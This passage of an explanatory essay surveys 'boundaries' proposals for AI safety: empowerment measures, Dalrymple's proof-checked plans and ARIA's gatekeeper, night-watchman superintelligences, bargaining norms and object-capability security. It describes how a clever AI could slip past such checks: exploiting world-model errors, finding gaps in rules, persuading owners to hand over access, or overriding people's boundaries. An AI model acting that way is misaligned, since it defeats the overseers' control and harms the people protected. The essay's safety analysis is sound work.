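Suppose three people have two options each, which gives a sum of ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5. If the machine leaves one person with only one option, that person's term rises to 1, and no gain to just one of the others can make up for it. But if the machine also gives both of the others five options, the sum falls to 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4, which counts as an improvement under the formula. To ensure that no gains to eight billion people could outweigh the loss of one person's last choice, ξ would have to be about 33. At that setting, the machine's decisions would depend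 almost entirely on whoever had the fewest options.

Heitzig and Potham also mention using their measure as a constraint, so that the AI may pursue other aims as long as total human power doesn't fall. This is closer to the idea of a boundary, but the AI could still take power from one person if others gained enough to make up for it. A separate limit for each person would prevent that, but it would also forbid many ordinary actions, such as renting the last vacant flat on a street, which leaves everyone else with one fewer option.

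### Narrow and wide boundaries

A commenter under Lakin's post on safety argues that every definition of a boundary has one of two problems. If the boundary is narrow, one can easily describe ways to torture or destroy a person without piercing it. If it is wide enough to prevent this, it becomes unworkable once other people have boundaries of the same kind. The commenter gives the absurd example of someone whose membrane is the whole American state they live in. Other people would have to pierce it all the time, so whether a piercing was acceptable would depend entirely on what the person had implicitly agreed to, and not on the membrane. The commenter concludes that no reasonably precise definition could both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety.

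Even much smaller protected areas would overlap heavily. In a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of one kilometre around one person would contain about 31,000 others, each with a protected circle of their own.

One respondent objects that the commenter has not shown this for every possible definition. The respondent accepts that boundaries overlap, and proposes considering many possible boundaries at once and weighting each. Friendships, families and companies would have boundaries too, but individual humans would get most of the weight. A question from Lakin's side of the thread is why the priority of individuals shouldn't simply be written in. The answer is that it could serve as a backstop, but might leave out dogs, or people outside the group the designers had in mind.

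Lakin also claims less than the commenter demands. He writes that the absence of piercing captures "a good chunk" of safety but not all of it, and he asks readers for violations that involve no piercing. On that reading, the examples in the thread usefully show what else a specification needs.

The commenter's argument is strongest against proposals that use the same boundary to protect everything. A specification could instead forbid nearly all interference with a person's body and brain, and apply a more flexible rule to their surroundings. Property law does something like this when it lets landowners keep strangers off a field but not a neighbour who has no other way to leave their own land. Such rules make overlapping claims workable, but they come from centuries of disputes about who needs what. Nobody has derived them from a Markov blanket, and a machine would have to learn them from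 people.

### Patches and a cleverer adversary

The commenter who invented Steve's case agrees that one could patch the definition to cover it, but doubts that patches can stop a hostile AI that thinks of gaps people miss. The commenter compares patching to keeping such an AI in a box by fixing every hole people can find. Steve would have little reason to feel safer after those fixes, because the AI could still find a hole that people had missed.

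The commenter thinks such an AI might arise from an existing proposal. Some researchers have suggested building an AI that carries out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. The commenter fears that a few fanatics who believe heretics deserve eternal torture could dominate the result. A correctly built AI would then have the goal of hurting Steve, and an earlier AI that enforced membranes would not stop it. The commenter would therefore use the intuition behind membranes to choose a different goal for the AI, one that gives each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts.

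The commenter limits this argument, saying that membranes might still be useful against less capable systems and against dangers that don't involve a clever AI trying to hurt someone. Many of the cases in this section are of that kind. For example, the assistant that parked on the bystander's square was not trying to get around a rule, and a rule that made it take account of the bystander could have helped.

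Another commenter argues that safety in engineering usually comes from simple measures that can hardly fail, with backups in case one does. For example, a plug that physically breaks the circuits is better than a software check at preventing a nuclear weapon from going off by accident. By that standard, a mathematical model of everyone's membranes looks too complicated to rely on. The reply is that engineers use complicated mathematics to check that a simple safeguard will work, and a theory of boundaries could be used the same way.

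A third commenter would use technology to make membranes better at defending themselves, in addition to making AI systems respect them. For a person's surroundings, this might mean keeping food in several places or making sure nobody controls every road out of town. Such measures work even against methods nobody has thought of, because a person with many independent options is harder to trap by any method. They would still fail against an adversary able to remove all the options at once.

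Empowerment has a similar advantage over a list of patches. A limit on how far someone's options may shrink applies however the machine shrinks them, whether with bolts, concrete or a purchase of land. A clever adversary would instead look for a difference between the measure and what people care about, as with the two broom cupboards. Heitzig and Potham write that their measures will almost certainly miss some subtle but important aspects of power, and that a machine which fully maximised the measures might drive those aspects to undesirable extremes. They therefore want the AI to favour actions that increase the measure without always choosing the highest-scoring one, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. Optimising less hard limits the damage from a mistake in the measure, but only if the machine keeps to that restriction.

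## Getting a superior mind to respect boundaries

Defining a boundary protects people only if something makes a powerful mind respect it. Researchers have proposed checking every plan before a machine may carry it out, putting one powerful AI in charge of guarding everyone, and relying on conventions between minds and on people's own defences. Each must work against a mind far more capable than the people it might harm.

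### Checking plans in advance

Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture would confine a superior mind, use it only to produce plans, and reject any plan that came without a proof of safety, so it doesn't depend on the mind caring about people. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), Dalrymple splits up jobs that one AI system might otherwise do. Some systems would learn how the world works and help people state what they want, others would search for plans, and others would carry them out.

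The proof refers to a world-model, a mathematical description of the relevant parts of the world that people understand as well as they understand existing science. Any single description could be wrong, so Dalrymple would use a set of models and accept a plan only if it is safe in all of them. Suppose the limit on the chance of serious harm is 1%. A plan has a 0.1% chance of serious harm in a model that experts consider 99% likely to be right, and a 50% chance in a rival model that they consider 1% likely. The weighted average is about 0.6%, so the plan would pass a check that averaged over the models, but it fails Dalrymple's check because the chance of harm in the rival model is above the limit.

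A commenter on the post illustrates the idea with the modest task of putting two strawberries with identical cells on a plate, with no other large-scale effect. If a hostile AI hid something harmful in its plan, the harm should show up in at least one model in the set, and the proof would fail. The set also has to be narrow enough for some useful plan to pass, because a set that included every conceivable disaster would rule out every plan. The commenter thought much of the difficulty lay in finding such a set, and that a small demonstration should be possible.

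A proof also needs a statement of what counts as safe. Dalrymple's "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" is that people can write one without describing everything they value ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). According to the hypothesis, there is a set of features of possible futures, all of which people can understand, that meets two conditions:

- If all the features stay near zero, humanity will very probably avoid an existential catastrophe.
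- Technology that science could reach can very probably keep them at zero.

Boundary violations are Dalrymple's main candidate for these features, and he was optimistic largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's work. But the hypothesis could be true even if boundaries are the wrong features. He also wanted the specification to guarantee everyone enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living. He compares the specification to law, where increasingly precise rules about what is definitely forbidden seem to have made life better without defining a good society.

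Dalrymple thinks that if any of the plan's assumptions is false, developers will find out before deployment, and the attempt will be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is plausible for the assumption that someone can construct the proofs, since nothing gets deployed without a proof. It is less plausible for the assumption of deontic sufficiency. If the specification left out starvation, a plan that destroyed people's crops could pass with a valid proof. Some of Dalrymple's AI systems would partly address this by searching for futures that satisfy the current specification but that people would strongly disapprove of. This search might well find the house enclosed in concrete. It is less likely to find a harm that people don't recognise when they see it, such as a slow change in what they want.

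People can check a proof even when the planner that produced it is much cleverer than they are. A beginner at chess can confirm checkmate without being able to find the moves that led to it, and a simple program can check a proof that only a superior mind could have found. The weak point is the world-model. A planner that searches billions of plans for one that passes will tend to find plans that pass because the model is wrong. The check also can't protect people from machines whose owners don't use it.

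### Dangers that start inside the boundary

A specification built on boundaries leaves out harm that begins inside a person. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin's April 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's plan, which reports his view that the architecture could stop people dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer. The machine would have to cross a person's Markov blanket to remove a tumour, because the tumour grows inside it, whereas a virus arrives from outside.

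In practice, the rule lets a machine prevent disease at the boundary but not treat it inside. The machine could keep out the virus that causes most cervical cancer, but it wouldn't be allowed to remove a tumour once it had formed or treat an infection that had already taken hold. This distinction has little to do with how serious a disease is. It doesn't fully match where diseases come from either, because tobacco smoke and some viruses cause cancer after crossing the boundary from outside.

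The loss is smaller than it first appears, because designing a cancer drug doesn't cross anyone's boundary, and human doctors could still prescribe it. If someone worked out the boundary protocols that Dalrymple hopes for, patients could also let the machine operate on them. But it still wouldn't treat people who can't ask, such as an unconscious patient with no doctor nearby. Dalrymple accepts such gaps because he only wants to prevent catastrophe while others work on a more ambitious form of alignment. He suggests that the founders might limit the system's main plan to some number of decades, though many cancer patients wouldn't live that long.

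### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple later marked the 2022 plan as largely outdated and referred readers to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme he led at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another system's actions and keep it within agreed limits. His example specification limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if the controller had done nothing. This resembles his test for piercing, with inaction as the baseline, but it counts injuries instead of boundary crossings.

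He hoped that demonstrations in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials would persuade rival developers to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems. In his model, cooperating is rational for them if the research takes less than about 15 years and in the meantime delivers more than about 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

This plan changed as AI advanced. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He cancelled the search for a team to train specialised AI systems for the programme because he thought ordinary models would soon have many of the necessary abilities. Nora Ammann, who has since become programme director, writes in the revised thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely,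 so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects sharing £22 million are testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include both systems for containing AI agents and the code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

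When Lakin published *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* in 2024, he told readers to see the discussion in the context of the plan that the British government was funding. Boundaries around people have dropped out of that plan, and Ammann's thesis contains nothing about them. The thesis does keep the idea of limiting the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The programme's tools are also meant to be general, so someone could still use them to write a specification about people's boundaries.

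The programme does now work on another of Critch's six examples, the digital firewall. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for internet connections to power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There is good evidence that this kind of boundary can hold. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter built to carry a crew. But software is a much easier case than a person, because engineers decide what states a program can be in and which inputs can reach it, and nobody has a comparable description of a human being's states and inputs.

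### One guard for everyone

Another approach is to build one AI that enforces boundaries against everyone else. Dalrymple's night-watchman, which he named after the minimal state in political philosophy, would do this by being more powerful than any rival. Its citizens might include AIs as well as people. Everyone could then safely have an AI of their own, because the night-watchman would stop them from going to war.

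Dalrymple also proposed an objective for the guard. A citizen scores zero if nobody has violated their boundary and they have a basic share of natural resources, and less than zero otherwise. The guard tries to make the lowest score as high as possible:

U = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the score of citizen i. The formula ranks outcomes very differently from a sum, as an example with three citizens shows.

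| Outcome | Scores | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person suffers badly | 0, 0, −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Everyone suffers mildly | −2, −2, −2 | −2 | −6 |

The second outcome is better by the minimum but worse by the sum. A guard that follows the minimum will never sacrifice one person to spare many others a smaller harm, which is the protection people usually want from a right.

However, the minimum ignores everyone but the worst-off person. Once one citizen is at −5, the guard has no reason to prefer (0, 0, −5) to (−5, −5, −5). Among eight billion people, somebody will almost always be in a terrible condition that the guard can't improve. If murder has the lowest possible score and victims continue to count after death, the guard has no reason to prevent further murders after the first.

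A standard fix is to compare the worst-off people first, then the next worst-off if they tie, and so on. The guard would then prevent the second murder. But it would still let everyone else fall from 0 to −4.9 to raise one person from −5 to −4.9. Heitzig and Potham's formula, which gives extra weight to people with little power, is a compromise between the minimum and the sum, though someone has to choose the weight. Someone also has to decide how severe a water shortage must be before it is as bad as a broken arm, and that choice can change who counts as worst off.

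### Whether the guard may cross an aggressor's boundary

In February 2023, Dalrymple wrote that a night-watchman must be able to threaten force credibly, but should perhaps only defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors". An attacker is therefore still a citizen whose score counts.

Suppose a man is about to stab a woman, which would put her at −10. The guard can hold him down, which would put him at −3. This raises the minimum from −10 to −3, so the guard does it. If there are five attackers, a guard that maximized the minimum would still stop the stabbing, which seems right, but a guard that maximized the sum would allow it, because holding all five down produces a total of −15.

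But the objective doesn't account for who started the fight. If locking the woman in a room would prevent the stabbing equally well and score −3 for her, the guard would have no preference between that and acting against the attacker. It also would not stop a thief if the only way hurt the thief more than the theft hurt the victim. An absolute ban on crossing boundaries would be no better, because the guard could not intervene in the stabbing.

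People generally think attackers lose some of their protection. To build this into the guard, a designer would have to define aggression. Warnings would reduce the number of hard cases, because few people would attack anyone in front of a guard they knew would stop them.

### Guards for countries and galaxies

Eric Neyman, an alignment researcher, independently developed a similar proposal in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). Neyman imagines the United States and China racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), then agreeing instead on a single system that keeps the peace. This night-watchman would stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and prevent anyone from building a rival that could defeat it. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night-watchman would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway,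 the night-watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone.

Neyman's system mainly protects countries. It would leave individual murders to the police. Neyman thinks it might also have to allow a Chinese invasion of Taiwan if China would not sign otherwise, though he would find that sad. He suggests that the system could settle unclear cases by working out a fair bargain between the world powers "in proportion to how much power they have". The powers might accept no other bargain, but this one would give the least protection to people with little power, who need it most.

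One commenter doubts that anyone could define violence precisely enough. For example, it is unclear whether China would be invading Taiwan if it sent police officers there to make arrests. Another commenter thinks that training an AI to be a good guard would probably also give it other values, so the signatories could not trust it to be neutral.

A guard must also watch people closely enough to catch someone making a biological weapon at home. A commenter points out that an AI inspector has an advantage over a human one, because its operators can erase everything it learned apart from its official report. Another replies that people would have little reason to believe the searches were only for weapons, and that governments would be tempted to use them for other purposes.

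*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, extends the idea to other stars. If one colony attacked another galaxy, the news might take millions of years to reach anyone who could respond. Forethought therefore proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system should carry its own nightwatchman. At its destination, the nightwatchman would remain stronger than anyone in the colony. It would enforce property rights and prevent anyone from destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise, the inhabitants would govern themselves.

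The code would leave many individuals unprotected. A colony that imprisoned a thousand dissidents would probably not cause astronomical suffering, so the nightwatchman might leave it alone. A broader code would protect the dissidents but would give the nightwatchman more power over how everyone lives.

Forethought also points out a difficulty with copying the nightwatchman. If all the nightwatchmen share one design, a single flaw could ruin every colony. If they have many designs, at least one is more likely to be flawed, and one rogue colony might be enough to destroy everything within its reach. For example, if each design independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using a single design gives a 1% chance that every nightwatchman is flawed. Using ten designs makes that almost impossible, but raises the chance that at least one is flawed to about 10%.

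Once people had a trustworthy guard, it would matter much less that other machines were more powerful than them, because the guard would protect them. But people would be just as weak relative to the guard. Neyman assumes that developers have already learned how to build AI systems they can trust. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the agreed code. Dalrymple acknowledged that if a nightwatchman ever failed, there would be no second chance. The approach helps by reducing the number of superior minds that must respect boundaries from many to one, but it doesn't explain how to make that one respect them.

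### Boundaries as a fallback in bargaining

A superior mind might also respect boundaries because this helps it deal with others. Critch's original bargaining argument concerns the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. When two people bargain over money and care only about the amount, the solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash gives each person what they would get without a deal, plus half of their combined gain from agreeing.

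Suppose Anna and Ben can make $100 by working together, and each has $20 at home to live on if they don't. Agreeing gains them $60, which they split equally, so each ends up with $50. Now suppose Anna can break into Ben's home and take his $20 if the talks fail. Her fallback rises to $40 and his falls to zero. They still gain $60 by agreeing, but Anna gets $70 and Ben gets $30, which is $20 less than before, even though nobody has broken in.

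Critch argues that a negotiator's fallback is fixed only if something protects it from what happens during the negotiation. For most people, that protected fallback is their home, and norms such as minding one's own business help keep it safe. Nash wrote about the problem in 1953, when he considered negotiators who could threaten each other.

The same question arises for Neyman's night-watchman. A commenter on Neyman's post observes that countries now bargain knowing that war is the last resort, so a night-watchman that banned war would have to provide another fallback. On Earth, the fallback might be that everyone keeps what they already own. In space nobody owns anything yet, so the founders might have to settle some very difficult questions before the night-watchman could begin operating.

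Critch's argument explains why people would want protected boundaries, but not why a much stronger party would grant them. If a machine can make $99 without Ben and $100 with him, and can also take everything he has, cooperating gains them only $1, and an even split gives Ben 50 cents. If Ben were sure to keep $20 even without an agreement, he would end up with at least $20 however strong the machine was, but something other than the bargain would have to protect that $20.

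### Respect for boundaries as a common norm

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch suggests where that protection might come from. He conjectures, but has not proved, that when living systems of almost any kind form colonies, they tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries. He thinks respect for boundaries may be a "Schelling" concept, one that different minds can settle on without first agreeing to it, much as two people who have lost each other in a city might both go to the main railway station. Such a norm would help these minds cooperate to everyone's benefit.

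Cells in a body and neighbours on a street give the conjecture some support. But Critch himself points out that when the same parties meet repeatedly, game theory allows a huge number of stable arrangements. These may include mutual respect, but also regular payments from the weak to the strong. A proof would have to show why the parties tend to settle on respect.

It would also have to deal with unequal power. Suppose a machine could gain 10 units by seizing what people own, but would then lose their cooperation, which is worth 1 unit a year. If the relationship has a 95% chance of continuing each year, the machine can expect 19 more units from cooperation, so respecting their property is better. If people's work is worth only 0.1 units a year to the machine, cooperation brings in an expected 1.9 units and seizure is better. Recognizing a boundary does not ensure respect for it, since people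 can see where a chicken's body ends and still kill chickens.

Critch offers a possible answer in his work on "acausal society", an imagined community of minds that never communicate but reason about how the others would behave. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes him as writing that respect for boundaries is probably a normal value in such a society. A powerful machine might then spare weaker beings because it would want still more powerful minds to spare it, even if people had nothing to offer. But the machine would have to care about minds that it may never meet, and believe that they would treat its behaviour towards people as relevant. Humans can imagine stronger aliens too, but few have become vegetarian in the hope that such aliens would spare them.

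### Strengthening people's own defences

According to Lakin's compilation, Mark Miller, a computer security researcher at the Foresight Institute, thinks AI safety has little to do with artificial intelligence as such and that the real problem is a gross imbalance of power. On this view, people become safe through good security, not because threats go away.

Miller's model is object-capability security, a way of designing software. On many computers, a photo editor runs with all the permissions of the person who opened it, so a malicious one could also read their tax records. In an object-capability system, a program can use a file only if someone has given it an unforgeable reference to that file. The editor receives a reference to one photo and nothing else. It could still ruin the photo, but it has no way to request the tax records. Engineers call this the principle of least authority,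 because each program gets only the access it needs.

The method doesn't require anyone to understand the program's intentions or judge which of its actions are harmful. It also makes permission specific, as Critch wanted for the electrician who comes to mend the wiring. Lakin's account of piercing supports this approach. In his account, piercing requires both a threat and an inadequate defence, so a good enough defence prevents it whatever the threat. Lakin disagrees with Dalrymple's idea of having an AI minimise boundary violations.

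Object-capability security can be applied directly to things that computers control, such as bank accounts, door locks and pacemakers, but it is much harder to apply to a body. A program can reach a file only through the operating system, which can refuse, whereas anyone standing close enough to a person can touch them without any system checking for permission. Vaccines, air filters and body armour make the body's boundary harder to cross in some ways, but none controls access as completely as a well-designed operating system does.

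In software, this kind of defence could survive a large gap in intelligence. If no reference leads to a file, cleverness alone won't produce one, provided the hardware and the security system have no flaws. A superior mind would look for flaws, so there is good reason to prove there are none, as ARIA's projects are trying to do. It could also persuade the owner to hand over the reference, and formal verification does not strengthen the human judgement needed to refuse.

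Stronger defences can also protect abusers. Forethought considers a future in which defence is so much easier than attack that every star system can keep out its neighbours. Inhabitants would be safe from invasion, but if their own rulers tortured them, nobody outside could intervene. To be protected as individuals, people would each need defences that work against their own government, which is usually best able to stop them from getting such defences.
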